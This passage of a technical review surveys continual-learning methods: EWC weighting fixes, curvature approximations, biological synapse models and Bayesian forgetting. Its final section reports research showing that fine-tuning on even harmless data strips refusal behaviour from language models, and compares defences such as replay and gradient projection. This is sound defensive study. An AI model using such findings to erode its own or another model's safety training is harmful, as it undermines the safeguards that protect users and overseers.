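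The examples' contributions shrink unevenly, so the penalty mostly protects performance on examples that are still difficult for the network, and a larger λ is not enough to correct this. Such a weighting makes sense for predicting the effect of a tiny change to the weights, which would hardly affect a confident answer. But later training can change the weights a lot, and users may most want to keep a task that the network already performs well.

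Mislabelled examples can make the weighting much worse. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, trained small networks to sort points into two classes after mislabelling 5% of the points. The networks fitted the mislabelled points badly, so those points had large gradients and accounted for 78% of the total importance. Most of the penalty therefore protected the network's response to errors in the data.

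The simplest repair is to make the network less confident while calculating importance. *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines*, a 2022 blog post, does this with a small multiplier in the loss. On the class-incremental version of split MNIST, accuracy was 54% with a multiplier of 0.005 and 27% without the change. The improvement also depended on other settings, including a limit on the size of gradients and a network with only one hidden layer. Still, 54% is far above the 20% that van de Ven and Tolias found for EWC on the same digits, so poor importance scores can explain part of EWC's failure there.

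### Logit reversal

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, published in March 2026, Liu and Chang propose multiplying every logit by −1 when calculating importance. Training and prediction use the ordinary logits.

Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 5, 0 and −1, and the first class is correct. The predicted probabilities are about 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002, and the squared gradient at the correct logit is only 0.00008. After reversal, the logits are −5, 0 and 1, and the correct class has a probability of 0.002, as if the network had made a bad mistake. The squared gradient is now 0.996. The more confident the network was, the closer the squared gradient after reversal gets to 1.

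Liu and Chang argue that the other classes then contribute little. This is true when there are many classes with similar logits, because the reversed probabilities are spread thinly among them. But in the example, the third class has a reversed probability of 0.73 and a squared gradient of 0.53, so the weights for the class with the lowest original probability get more than half as much importance at this point as those for the correct class.

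Liu and Chang criticise memory aware synapses (MAS) for a similar fault, which they call redundant protection. In MAS, the gradient at a logit is proportional to the logit, so weights that produce a large negative logit for a class get high importance scores even though the class's probability is almost zero. Protecting those weights does little for the old task and makes the new one harder to learn.

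The paper compares final accuracy on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network learned them in stages and kept no old images:

| Order of learning | EWC (%) | MAS (%) | EWC with logit reversal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes, then 10 stages of 5 | 5.76 | 13.72 | 58.94 |
| 40 classes, then 20 stages of 3 | 3.73 | 7.86 | 43.43 |
| 5 stages of 20 | 20.78 | 45.33 | 54.80 |
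| 10 stages of 10 | 10.60 | 24.36 | 35.02 |
| 20 stages of 5 | 5.28 | 11.47 | 17.17 |

The largest gain, 53 percentage points, came when the first stage contained half of the classes. A network can score up to 50% in that setting by retaining the first stage and learning nothing else, so strong protection is especially valuable. With 20 equal stages, logit reversal more than tripled the accuracy, but the network still misclassified five out of six images.

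Plain EWC did very badly in these experiments. In every row, its accuracy is within a point of what a network would get by recognising only the classes from the last stage. On CIFAR-100 it scored 10.62% after ten equal stages and 5.48% after twenty, whereas *EFC++* reports 31% and 17% for plain EWC. Logit reversal raised the scores to 29.41% and 18.00%, about the same as those *EFC++* figures. The comparison is rough, but much of the apparent gain may come from a weak baseline.

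The batched Fisher estimate could be one reason for the weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, and their published pseudocode squares the gradient of a whole batch. Near the end of training, the ordinary loss gradients of individual examples almost cancel within a batch, which makes the importance estimate too small. The reversed loss is far from a minimum, so its gradients need not cancel, and logit reversal may be correcting this error as well as the one it was designed to fix.

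Some of the improvement could also come from larger importance values overall. For images from one CIFAR-100 class, Liu and Chang added up the importance of the final-layer weights for each of five classes. The correct class received 56% of the total with EWC, 33% with MAS and 62% with logit reversal, but the total was about 170 times larger with logit reversal than with EWC. In this case, logit reversal changed the strength of the penalty far more than its distribution among classes, and a larger λ can also increase the strength.

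Wiest tuned λ separately for each method and found less consistent gains. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions of 200 kinds of object, EWC scored 59.81% and logit reversal 56.87%. The two methods tied on a sequence of language tasks. On a task of labelling every pixel of a photograph, logit reversal scored 30.8% and EWC 9.5%.

Liu and Chang do not claim that their method is the best available. On CIFAR-100 with 20 equal stages, its accuracy averaged over all stages was 35.3%, while two other methods that store no old images reached 41.8% and 43.2%. Their method helped outside image classification, when a pretrained model learned four tasks that combine images and text. Average accuracy at the end was 52.59%, compared with 42.99% for EWC, and the two methods were equally accurate on the newest task.

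### Level-set normalisation

Logit reversal works only for classification. Wiest looks for a more general repair by asking what the penalty should preserve. When the penalty uses the full empirical Fisher matrix, rather than only the diagonal that EWC keeps, it approximates the squared change in each old example's loss. If the loss is very flat for an example, the network's output can change a lot before the loss changes much, so the penalty hardly resists it.

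Think of the loss as height on a map and the network's output as a position. All the outputs with the same loss form a contour line, or level set. EWC charges for the change in height, while Wiest's method charges for the distance from the contour line, however gentle the slope. The importance of weight i becomes

average over old examples n of g²_{n,i} / (s_n + τ)

where

- g_{n,i} is the gradient of example n's loss with respect to weight i;
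- s_n is the sum of the squared gradients at the network's outputs for that example;
- τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Without the division by s_n, this estimate is the empirical Fisher. With two classes and 99% confidence, the gradients at the outputs are −0.01 and 0.01, so s_n, the sum of their squares, is 0.0002. The squared gradient at the correct output is 0.0001, and dividing it by s_n gives 0.5. At 60% confidence, 0.16 divided by 0.32 is also 0.5. The division therefore makes the two examples count equally, apart from the effect of τ.

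Wiest sets τ to 1% of the median value of s_n. Since s_n shrinks with the square of the network's remaining uncertainty, an example with a tenth of the typical uncertainty counts about half as much as it would without τ. An example that the network fits perfectly still contributes nothing, so the normalisation only delays the vanishing of importance.

Level-set normalisation is much less sensitive to bad labels. In the experiment with 5% of points mislabelled, those points supplied 5.4% of the importance instead of 78%. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, Wiest mislabelled a quarter of the training images. Accuracy fell from 56% to 28% with EWC, but only from 60% to 53% with level-set normalisation.

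The most careful comparison used ImageNet-R, split into ten stages of 20 classes. Wiest chose λ on separate validation images, from five values fixed in advance, and ran each method once on each of ten class orderings. Average accuracy rose from 64.16% with EWC to 66.16% with level-set normalisation, a gain of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). The sampled Fisher scored 64.77%, which was not significantly better than the empirical Fisher.

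This is good evidence for a small improvement, about a ninth of the gap between EWC and training on all the classes together, which gave 81.99%. Both methods did best with the largest of the five λ values, so a stronger penalty might have improved either of them and changed the difference between them.

Normalisation had no detectable benefit on three language tasks with a three-billion-weight model. The average score was 57.0% with EWC, 56.9% with normalisation and 57.0% with no protection, while joint training reached 63.9%. Correcting the weights given to old examples evidently does not help much when the penalty itself does not improve the average score.

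### Weights that act together

Suppose the loss on task A is 50(θ₁ − θ₂)², so only the difference between the two weights matters, and training has made them equal. The curvature for each weight is 100. With λ = 1, the EWC penalty is therefore 50 times the sum of the squared changes in the two weights.

| Change in θ₁ and θ₂ | True cost on task A | EWC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 1 | 0 | 100 |
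| θ₁ rises by 1, θ₂ falls by 1 | 200 | 100 |

The penalty increases when both weights move by the same amount in the same direction, even though this does not change the loss. It is also too small when they move equally in opposite directions, which raises the loss by twice the penalty. No value of λ can correct both errors, because doubling it would fix the second but also double the penalty on the harmless change.

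The error can be much larger with more weights. *Layers Matter* (2026) proves that for a group of d weights, the curvature in the steepest direction can be anywhere from 1 to d times the average on the diagonal. In the example, d is 2 and the ratio is 2, the maximum. Two layers can therefore have the same average importance on the diagonal but differ greatly in how much damage a change can do. According to the paper, the curvature of trained networks is often concentrated in a few directions, which pushes the ratio towards d.

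De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, measured the error directly in a network small enough that they could calculate the full Fisher matrix. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned two split-MNIST tasks. On a scale where 1 means two matrices have the same pattern, the diagonal scored about 0.09 against the full matrix, and a penalty that treats every weight equally scored about 0.01. EWC reduced forgetting compared with no protection, and the full matrix reduced it further.

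*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that estimating and storing a full Fisher matrix still takes too much compute and memory for large language models. Most repairs therefore keep only some of the interactions between weights.

The best-known compromise uses one block of the matrix for each layer and ignores interactions between layers. A layer that connects 500 units to 500 others has 250,000 weights, so its block would have 62.5 billion entries. Kronecker factoring replaces the block with two 500 × 500 matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how its outputs jointly affect the loss. Together they have 500,000 entries, twice as many as a diagonal penalty for the same layer. This saving depends on assuming that the two kinds of variation are independent.

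*Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* tested this method on 50 permuted MNIST tasks, where it almost matched a network trained on all the data together. At λ = 3, the network did about equally well on the first task and the newest. No λ worked as well for the diagonal version, which always had lower accuracy on both tasks than the Kronecker version.

The same paper reports results for a network trained on five image collections in turn, from handwritten digits to the photographs of CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 85.40% with Kronecker factoring and 82.71% with the diagonal estimate. The gain was 0.7 points on the digits and 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. The better curvature estimate helped mostly by leaving the network freer to learn the last tasks.

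That result points to overprotection, in which a penalty prevents changes that would do little harm to performance on the old tasks. Overprotection gets worse as tasks accumulate. If every task adds the same importance to a weight, the penalty after nine tasks is nine times as strong as after one, and a tenth task with equal curvature moves the weight only a tenth of the way to the value that is best for that task. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar result for a simple network of fixed size, in which the room EWC leaves for new information shrinks as a power of the number of tasks. It proposes adding units to the network during learning.

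Some of this stiffening is correct, because a weight that matters to ten tasks should settle on a compromise among them. The penalty overprotects when it also stiffens directions that no old task uses, as in the example where both weights rise together. Kronecker factoring helps with this but can't make up for a badly chosen λ. At λ = 100, the network in the permuted MNIST experiment retained the first task perfectly but could not learn new ones well.

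Recent results on larger models are less impressive. *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model on recordings of companies' earnings calls. On the new recordings, the model got 34.26% of words wrong with a small Kronecker-factored penalty and 35.23% with the diagonal one. On the old task, the error was also lower with the Kronecker-factored penalty, by 0.36 points. Fine-tuning without a penalty gave the lowest error on the new recordings, 31.94%. With only five runs of each method, none of these differences was statistically significant.

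Another way to reduce computation is to calculate curvature for only a few weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by freezing its original weights and training small added matrices. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) apply the penalty only to those matrices. They tried diagonal scores, Kronecker-factored blocks and a version that includes interactions between paired matrices. When they fine-tuned a Llama model for mathematics, the penalty balanced learning and forgetting better than methods that ignore curvature. The penalty needs data that represent the model's earlier abilities, but a small substitute sample was enough when the original training data were unavailable.

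Sometimes a single direction captures most of the curvature. In the two-weight example, the full matrix can be described by the direction in which θ₁ rises and θ₂ falls, because only movement along it increases the loss. Storing one direction takes one number per weight, the same as storing the diagonal. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single direction approximately describes the Fisher matrix of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. EWC with this estimate, used alongside replay, nearly eliminated forgetting on two simple image collections and roughly halved it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. This result may depend on a special property of diffusion models, so it is weak evidence that one direction would be enough for a classifier or a language model.

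### Far from the old solution

Even if EWC's quadratic bowl has exactly the right curvature at the old weights, it can have the wrong height further out.

Suppose a two-class network is 99% confident in the correct class, and a single weight equals the difference between the two logits. The weight is then about 4.6, and the curvature of the loss is 0.0099. If later training lowers the weight by 6, the quadratic penalty with λ = 1 is ½ × 0.0099 × 6², or about 0.18. The loss actually rises by 1.61, nine times as much, and the probability of the correct class falls to about 20%. This happens because the loss is nearly flat around a confident answer but becomes steep as the logit difference approaches zero and turns negative. The exact Fisher therefore gives the correct curvature at the old weights but too little protection against a large change.

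Success requires the solutions to all the tasks to lie close enough together for every stored approximation to stay accurate. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this the locality assumption in *Local vs Global continual learning*. When they increased the distance between solutions, methods that rely on the assumption performed poorly. Replay doesn't need it, because a program can use stored examples to estimate the old loss at any setting of the weights.

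Their analysis also implies that, if the quadratic approximation is accurate, a network can avoid forgetting by changing its weights only in directions where the old losses are flat. Theoretical work on a simplified kind of network suggests that the number of steep directions grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a network with a million weights might have only about a thousand. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' measurements, the number grew more slowly than the number of tasks. There may therefore be plenty of room for new learning close to the old solution, though a diagonal penalty can't identify most of it.

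The stored Fisher can also go out of date. It describes the old task's curvature at the old weights, but each new task moves the weights, and the curvature may be different there. De Haan and colleagues suspect that this is why the full Fisher matrix preserved less accuracy on the first task than their method, equilibrium Fisher control, even though the old task's loss rose by a similar amount with both.

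Equilibrium Fisher control stores only the diagonal, but it applies the protection to the activity of units instead of adding a fixed penalty to the loss. For each new example, the network settles into a state that balances the new answer against a signal protecting old weights before its weights change. The strength of the protection therefore depends on the example and the current weights. On the class-incremental version of split MNIST, the method scored 51.4%, compared with 20.2% for the best ordinary penalty and 71.1% for a replay method with 200 stored examples. On 200 classes of small photographs, it scored only 8.8%, compared with 60.0% for joint training. Settling is also slow, and de Haan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not scale well to larger networks.

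Even the full Fisher matrix did not solve the class-incremental problem in a small network, because a more accurate curvature estimate still gives the network no comparison between old and new classes.

It is not clear how much out-of-date curvature matters in general. In the experiment with 50 permuted MNIST tasks, recalculating the curvature of every old task at the latest weights made no significant difference. The weights may have stayed close enough to the earlier solutions for the old estimates to remain accurate. If the weights move further, recalculating importance requires the old examples, and anyone who still has those can use them for replay.

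## Synapse models with several internal states

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and most related methods store one old value and one importance score for each weight, and many update them only when a task ends. Models of biological synapses have several variables that change continually, some within minutes and others over years. These variables let a synapse hold a change provisionally until later activity confirms it, which a single importance score does not allow.

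### Tags, a shared protein and a switch

Clopath, Ziegler and colleagues (2008), in *Tag-Trigger-Consolidation*, built a mathematical model of synaptic tagging and capture. It describes hundreds of synapses on one neuron, using four variables:

- h is 1 if a synapse has a tag for potentiation, and 0 otherwise.
- l is 1 if it has a tag for depression (weakening). A synapse can't have both tags at once.
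- p is the amount of plasticity-related protein in the neuron, from 0 to about 1, and all the synapses share it.
- z is the synapse's long-term state, which settles at 0 (weak) or 1 (strong).

The strength of a synapse is

w = w₀(1 + h − 0.5l + 2z)

where w₀ is the strength of a weak synapse with no tag. A potentiation tag doubles the strength of such a synapse, but tags disappear at random, after an hour on average for potentiation and an hour and a half for depression. Early LTP and the tag are therefore the same thing in this model.

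The neuron makes the protein only while more than 40 synapses have tags. When the number falls below this threshold, p decays over about an hour. Without a tag or without protein, z has two stable values, 0 and 1. If a synapse has a potentiation tag and p is above 0.47, the stable value at 0 disappears and z moves towards 1. A depression tag has the opposite effect.

The simulated slice experiments stimulate groups of 100 synapses, 30 of which are already strong, so the average strength starts at 1.6w₀. A weak train of pulses leaves about 30 potentiation tags and 10 depression tags. The total strength rises by (30 − 0.5 × 10)/160, or about 16%, close to the 15% in the simulations. Forty tags is the threshold for making protein, so the neuron makes it for a few minutes at most, and the increase fades within two hours. Strong stimulation tags nearly all the synapses and keeps the number of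 tags above 40 for about 90 minutes. The strength increases by 22% and stays elevated for more than ten simulated hours.

The model also reproduces the two-pathway experiments. Weak stimulation of one group of synapses had a lasting effect when strong stimulation of another group came half an hour before or after it, but not when it came two hours before. A second group could reach late LTP while protein synthesis was blocked, because protein from the first group's stimulation was still available.

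This agreement is only modest evidence for the model, which has more than a dozen parameters and came after most of the experiments it reproduces. Its predictions are more informative. Because synapses share the protein, identical neurons that receive the same stimulus should sometimes split into two groups, one that consolidates many synapses and one that consolidates none, depending on whether enough synapses happen to be tagged.

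The model also fails to match some experimental results. Clopath and colleagues could not use it to reproduce the finding that slow stimulation resets a tag after five minutes but not after 10 or 15. In the model, a synapse that has switched to the strong state cannot undergo late LTP again, although real inputs can. Wang, Schweizer and colleagues reported late LTP without early LTP in 2026, which the model cannot produce because its tag is the early increase in strength.

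The model, unlike the slice experiments, clearly explains how consolidated synapses are protected from overwriting. A consolidated synapse changes permanently only if it receives the opposite tag while p is high. Later activity that tags just a few synapses cannot trigger production of the protein, so its effects fade and the old pattern returns. This protection does not depend on how important a synapse is, because a strong event suspends it for every synapse that the event tags. Dopamine lowers the threshold for producing the protein, and with enough dopamine a single tag can trigger it. Importance in this model is mainly a property of the new event, rather than of the old weight as in EWC.

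Consolidation can also matter for a whole network. Zenke and Laborieux describe a simulated network of spiking neurons that learned three stimuli by forming groups of strongly connected neurons. Without consolidation, the input connections lost their selectivity, and only one group stayed active, whatever the stimulus. Surprisingly, consolidation mattered most for these connections. Activity circulating within the groups weakened the input connections whenever no stimulus was present.

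### The cascade model

Clopath's model is based on slice experiments, while another line of work began by calculating how long any memory could survive in synapses that keep storing new ones.

Suppose each synapse is either weak or strong, and each new memory flips it with probability q. The trace of an old memory then shrinks exponentially as new ones arrive. An "ideal observer", who can inspect every synapse, loses the trace in the noise after roughly

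ln(q√N) / q

further memories, where N is the number of synapses. With q = 0.5 and ten billion synapses, that is about 22 memories. Multiplying the number of synapses by ten thousand raises it only to about 31. (The formula leaves out constant factors, so these numbers are rough.) Lowering q makes memories last longer, but it also makes each one fainter from the start.

The cascade model, which Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed in 2005, gives each synapse a depth as well as a strength. A weak synapse that potentiates moves to the shallowest strong state, from which it can easily switch back. If a strong synapse receives another potentiating event, its strength stays the same but it may move to a deeper state. The probability of switching back falls exponentially with depth. If each level halved it, for example, a synapse at the fifth level would be a sixteenth as likely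 to switch back as one at the first.

*Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* uses the same rule in a model of choice. Each reward either strengthens the synapses behind the chosen action or moves those already strong to deeper states. A synapse's depth therefore reflects how consistently experience has pushed it in one direction, and the model needs no separate calculation of importance or signal that a task has ended.

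Shallow synapses pick up new memories quickly, while deep synapses keep old ones. A memory's trace fades roughly as 1/t instead of exponentially, where t is the number of memories stored since. Both the trace's initial strength and its lifetime grow with √N.

### A chain of beakers

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, replaced the levels with a chain of continuous variables. They compare it to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker, u₁, is the strength of the synapse. Potentiation pours liquid in and depression takes it out. The other levels are hidden, and each changes according to

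C_k × (rate of change of u_k) = g_(k−1) (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k (u_(k+1) − u_k)

where

- u_k is the level in beaker k, measured from its resting value;
- C_k is the area of the beaker, which doubles at each step (1, 2, 4 and so on);
- g_k is the width of the tube from beaker k to the next, which halves at each step (1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on).

The first beaker has no neighbour on its left, and the last one drains slowly into a reservoir at level zero.

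Take a chain of three beakers, all at zero, and add one unit to the first:

| Time step | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.773 | 0.111 | 0.001 |

In the first step, an eighth of a unit flows into the second beaker. That beaker is twice as wide, so its level rises by only a sixteenth.

Liquid also flows back from the deeper beakers to the first, which protects old learning. Suppose one synapse has just potentiated, with levels (1, 0, 0), while a long history of potentiation has filled another to (1, 1, 1). Both have the same strength. A single depression event then removes one unit from the first beaker of each. The first synapse drops to (0, 0, 0) and stays there. The second drops to (0, 1, 1), but its deeper beakers start to refill the first beaker, and after ten steps its strength is back to about 0.59 without new stimulation.

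The second beaker acts on the first much like the spring in EWC. But the beaker model's spring has the same stiffness for every synapse, and its anchor moves as the second beaker fills or empties. A synapse gets extra protection only from its own history, which may be a poor guide to importance if a few updates were enough to learn something essential.

### The gain in memory lifetime

With these beaker and tube sizes, the trace of a memory fades roughly as 1/√t. This is the slowest power-law decay possible for a synapse with a limited range of strengths, because with any slower decay, the remaining traces of old memories would make the strength keep growing. The lifetime of a memory grows almost in proportion to N, rather than to √N as in the cascade model. For a human brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate that capacity could be almost ten million times larger than with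 √N growth.

This takes few variables because a chain's longest timescale quadruples with each added beaker. Ten beakers cover about two million time steps. The levels can also be stored with low precision. In one simulation, the slowest variable had only two possible values.

The estimate rests on the strong assumptions that memories are random and unrelated, that they arrive at a steady rate, and that potentiation balances depression. Performance drops drastically without that balance. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* points out that such analyses present each memory only once, whereas animals often meet the same situation repeatedly. The ideal observer also gives an upper limit, because a real neuron can read only its own synapses.

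Benna and Fusi tested their synapse model in two simple networks that had to recall random patterns. The number of patterns the networks could recall grew in proportion to the number of neurons, as the theory predicts. But in a network where every neuron connects to every other, the number of synapses grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the ten-million-fold gain is not an estimate of how much a person could remember.

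Memory capacity can also be increased without making synapses more complicated. *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory* describes a model with simple synapses in which capacity increases roughly in proportion to the number of dendrites. This fits rather well with evidence that mice store different motor skills on different dendritic branches.

### Agents that relearn faster

Neural networks trained on real tasks violate most of these assumptions. Their updates are correlated and rarely balanced, and Zenke and Laborieux suggest this is why the cascade model had little success in deep networks.

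The chain did somewhat better in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2018), which tested it in agents that learn from rewards. The simplest agent searched a 10 × 10 grid for a reward that moved between opposite corners every 10,000 episodes. It kept a table of how good each action was in each square, with three beakers per entry. After the first few switches, it found a good route much sooner than an ordinary agent. The hidden values still recorded the old location and pulled the visible ones back towards it.

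The researchers then trained a deep network alternately on two small games, balancing a pole on a cart (Cart-Pole) and catching falling fruit (Catcher). Each weight had a chain of 30 variables. Ordinary agents, which lacked these chains, could learn either game from scratch, but after training on Catcher they often failed to relearn Cart-Pole, whatever their learning rate. The agent with chains relearned it quickly every time. It also kept its advantage when the stretches of training were much shorter or longer, as expected from a synapse with many timescales.

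The chains received no signal when the game changed, which is an advantage over EWC and synaptic intelligence, but other parts of the agent did depend on that information. Like the Atari agent in the EWC experiments, it had separate offsets and multipliers for each game. The researchers also emptied its store of recent experience and restarted its exploration at every switch. The main measure was how fast the agent relearned a game, and relearning a game quickly is a weaker achievement than still being able to play it.

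In another experiment, the agent learned Cart-Pole with no stored experience. A good player rarely sees the pole tilt far, so an ordinary agent forgets how to recover and then fails when the pole does tilt. The chains mostly prevented this. On Catcher, the chains didn't help, and the ordinary agent learned slightly faster.

The tasks are small, with three runs per agent. In early trials on Atari games, agents with chains struggled to match ordinary ones, and Kaplanis and colleagues did not know why. The method also needs 30 numbers for each weight, although it took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

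In the grid experiment, one version of the agent let liquid flow to the deeper beakers faster for recently used values. This version found the reward again fastest after a switch. Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that importance scores like those in EWC could control the flow in a similar way, combining the two approaches.

### Choosing what to consolidate

Chains consolidate every change to some extent. In *A computational model for continual learning and synaptic consolidation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Bern, Leimer argues that a network should consolidate only some of its changes. In the model Leimer developed with Michael Herzog and Walter Senn, each synapse has a fast component that decays and a slow one that lasts. As in tagging and capture, a change reaches the slow component only if the synapse has a tag and new proteins are available.

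The decay allows the fast component to change a lot, so the network learns quickly, because changes that are not consolidated fade instead of accumulating. The rule with two components learns test problems in which similar patterns need different responses in different contexts, while a rule with one component suffers catastrophic forgetting on them.

The model could also explain why people get better at fine visual judgements with practice, but much less so when two kinds of stimulus alternate at random. This link to human behaviour is some evidence for the model, but success on small sets of patterns is weak evidence that the method would work in a large network.

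*Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* (Laborieux et al., 2021) applies the cascade idea to networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. During training, each weight takes its sign from a hidden number. Repeated updates in the same direction increase this number's magnitude without changing the weight. The researchers found that hidden numbers with larger magnitudes mark more important weights, so they shrank any update that would move a hidden number towards zero, and shrank it more the larger the magnitude.

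The method worked about as well as EWC on permuted MNIST, without task boundaries or a separate calculation of importance. It also helped when a network was trained on successive portions of a single dataset. On CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, accuracy was close to that of a network trained on all the data together. But these are small image benchmarks, and the method relies on a hidden number that ordinary weights do not have.

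### Penalties that stiffen and weights that forget

Penalties that only accumulate eventually leave a network unable to learn anything new, as they did when EWC stored random patterns. Researchers sometimes call this catastrophic remembering.

Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, attribute this stiffening to exact Bayesian updating, which gives every past task equal weight forever. It also counts repeated data as new evidence, which makes the network overconfident. Their method therefore aims for the posterior given only the last N tasks. In principle, each update multiplies in the evidence from the newest task and divides out that from the task that has just left the window.

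The learner no longer has that old task's data, so the researchers assume that all the tasks in the window contributed equally and remove 1/N of the total. Each weight has a mean μ, its best estimate, and a standard deviation σ, its uncertainty. The mean changes by

−σ² × gradient + (σ² / Nσ₀²)(μ₀ − μ)

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the values before any training. The first term is ordinary learning with σ² as the learning rate, so a weight changes less the more certain it is. The second slowly pulls the weight back to where it started.

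The effect on stiffness is easier to see from the precision, 1/σ², which plays the same part as accumulated importance in EWC. For small updates, the rule for σ amounts to

new precision = old precision + curvature − (old precision − 1/σ₀²) / N

Suppose the precision starts at 1 and every task adds a curvature of 1. Without forgetting, the precision reaches 201 after 200 tasks, and the learning rate falls to about 0.5% of its initial value. With N = 10, the precision levels off at 11 and the learning rate at about 9%. This is almost the same as online EWC with γ = 0.9. However, the new method also lets the weights drift back, and it can update after every minibatch, without task boundaries.

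Bonnet and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of 200 permuted MNIST tasks, which is long by the standards of this research, although each task only shuffles the pixels of the same digit images in a new way. The method beat established consolidation methods both in final accuracy and in learning the late tasks. They note that a similar Bayesian method without a forgetting term suffers from catastrophic remembering. Their method also beat conventional training on CIFAR-100, but in the easier task-incremental version. It has to sample the weights repeatedly to measure uncertainty, which adds computation.

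The window size, N, is still a compromise. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which extends the method to weights of +1 and −1, describes N as a forgetting horizon. A small N returns the weights to their starting state sooner, while a large N can make the network rigid again. *On-device synaptic memory consolidation using Fowler-Nordheim quantum-tunneling* describes a similar choice in hardware, where a shared voltage signal can make electronic synapses retain old patterns, as EWC does, or forget them gradually, as a cascade does.

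The shape of the forgetting curve matters as well as its speed. Removing 1/N of the total at each update makes old evidence fade exponentially. With N = 10, a task's contribution to the precision falls to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 more tasks. In a chain of beakers where memory traces fade as 1/√t, a trace is still about 14% as strong after 50 further memories as it was after one. The first figure measures precision and the second measures trace strength, but a chain with enough beakers should keep some trace of the distant past for much longer than exponential forgetting would.

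Neither rule accounts for how important a task was. Anything the network should keep permanently fades at the same rate as everything else it learned at the time, unless training repeats it.

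## Protecting safety training in language models during later fine-tuning

A language model's safety training often doesn't last through later fine-tuning, even when the new data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused nearly all harmful requests. After training on only 100 harmless examples, some fulfilled up to 85.7% of such requests, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

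The loss of safety training during later fine-tuning looks like catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the first task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), with importance calculated on examples of refusals, is an obvious candidate for preventing it, but so far it has done much worse than replay.

### Safety training as the first task

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. The company controls the training procedure and still has its safety examples, but doesn't choose the data.

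The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They included the harmless requests so that the model would not learn to refuse anything with an alarming word in it. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, the sentiment of film reviews or Python programming. Finally, they sent it harmful requests from three other collections, and a second model judged whether its answers were unsafe.

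They compared ordinary fine-tuning with six methods from research on forgetting:

- EWC used importance scores from the safety training.
- Distillation penalised differences between the model's last layer of internal activity and that of a saved copy, using only the customer's data.
- Replay with stored outputs kept a few hundred safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data, together with the safety-trained model's raw scores for the possible next words. Training penalised changes in those scores.
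- Gradient projection also kept safety examples, but used them to remove the part of an update that would raise the loss on them.
- Refresh learning replayed safety examples and added a brief unlearning step before each update.
- Model merging combined the weight changes from the two stages of training after both had finished.

In the table, "harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, and "score" is its percentage on the new task.

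| Method | Maths: harmful | Maths: score | Sentiment: harmful | Sentiment: score | Code: harmful | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Distillation | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Replay with stored outputs | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
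| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Model merging | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

With EWC, the model still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests after learning mathematics. After learning to program, it fulfilled far fewer than with ordinary fine-tuning, but it scored less than half as high on programming. The penalty seems to have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for programming. Tuning λ separately for each task might have improved both results, especially in mathematics, where EWC lowered the score by only one point and the penalty could have been stronger.

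The three methods that kept safety examples all held the rate of harmful answers below 2% on every task. Gradient projection was arguably the best of the three on this harmless data, because it barely lowered scores on the new tasks.

Replay with stored outputs did best overall because it also worked when some of the customer's data were harmful. When a tenth of the data were harmful, the model fulfilled 81% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over the three tasks, compared with 13% with gradient projection and 3% with either distillation or replay with stored outputs. With a larger harmful share, tested only on mathematics, the rate rose above 55% with distillation but stayed below 5% with replay.

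The distillation results need checking. On all three tasks, the reported percentage of harmful answers is the same to one decimal place with and without harmful data, which may be a copying error.

Mixing safety examples into the harmful data without stored outputs, an existing safety method, led to an average of 6.5% harmful answers, compared with 3.2% for replay. The stored outputs may therefore have halved the failures. Lisa, another existing method, alternates between safety data and new data. It matched replay's 3.2% but scored somewhat lower in mathematics and programming. Replay also needed few examples, since on mathematics, cutting the store from 250 examples to 50 raised harmful answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

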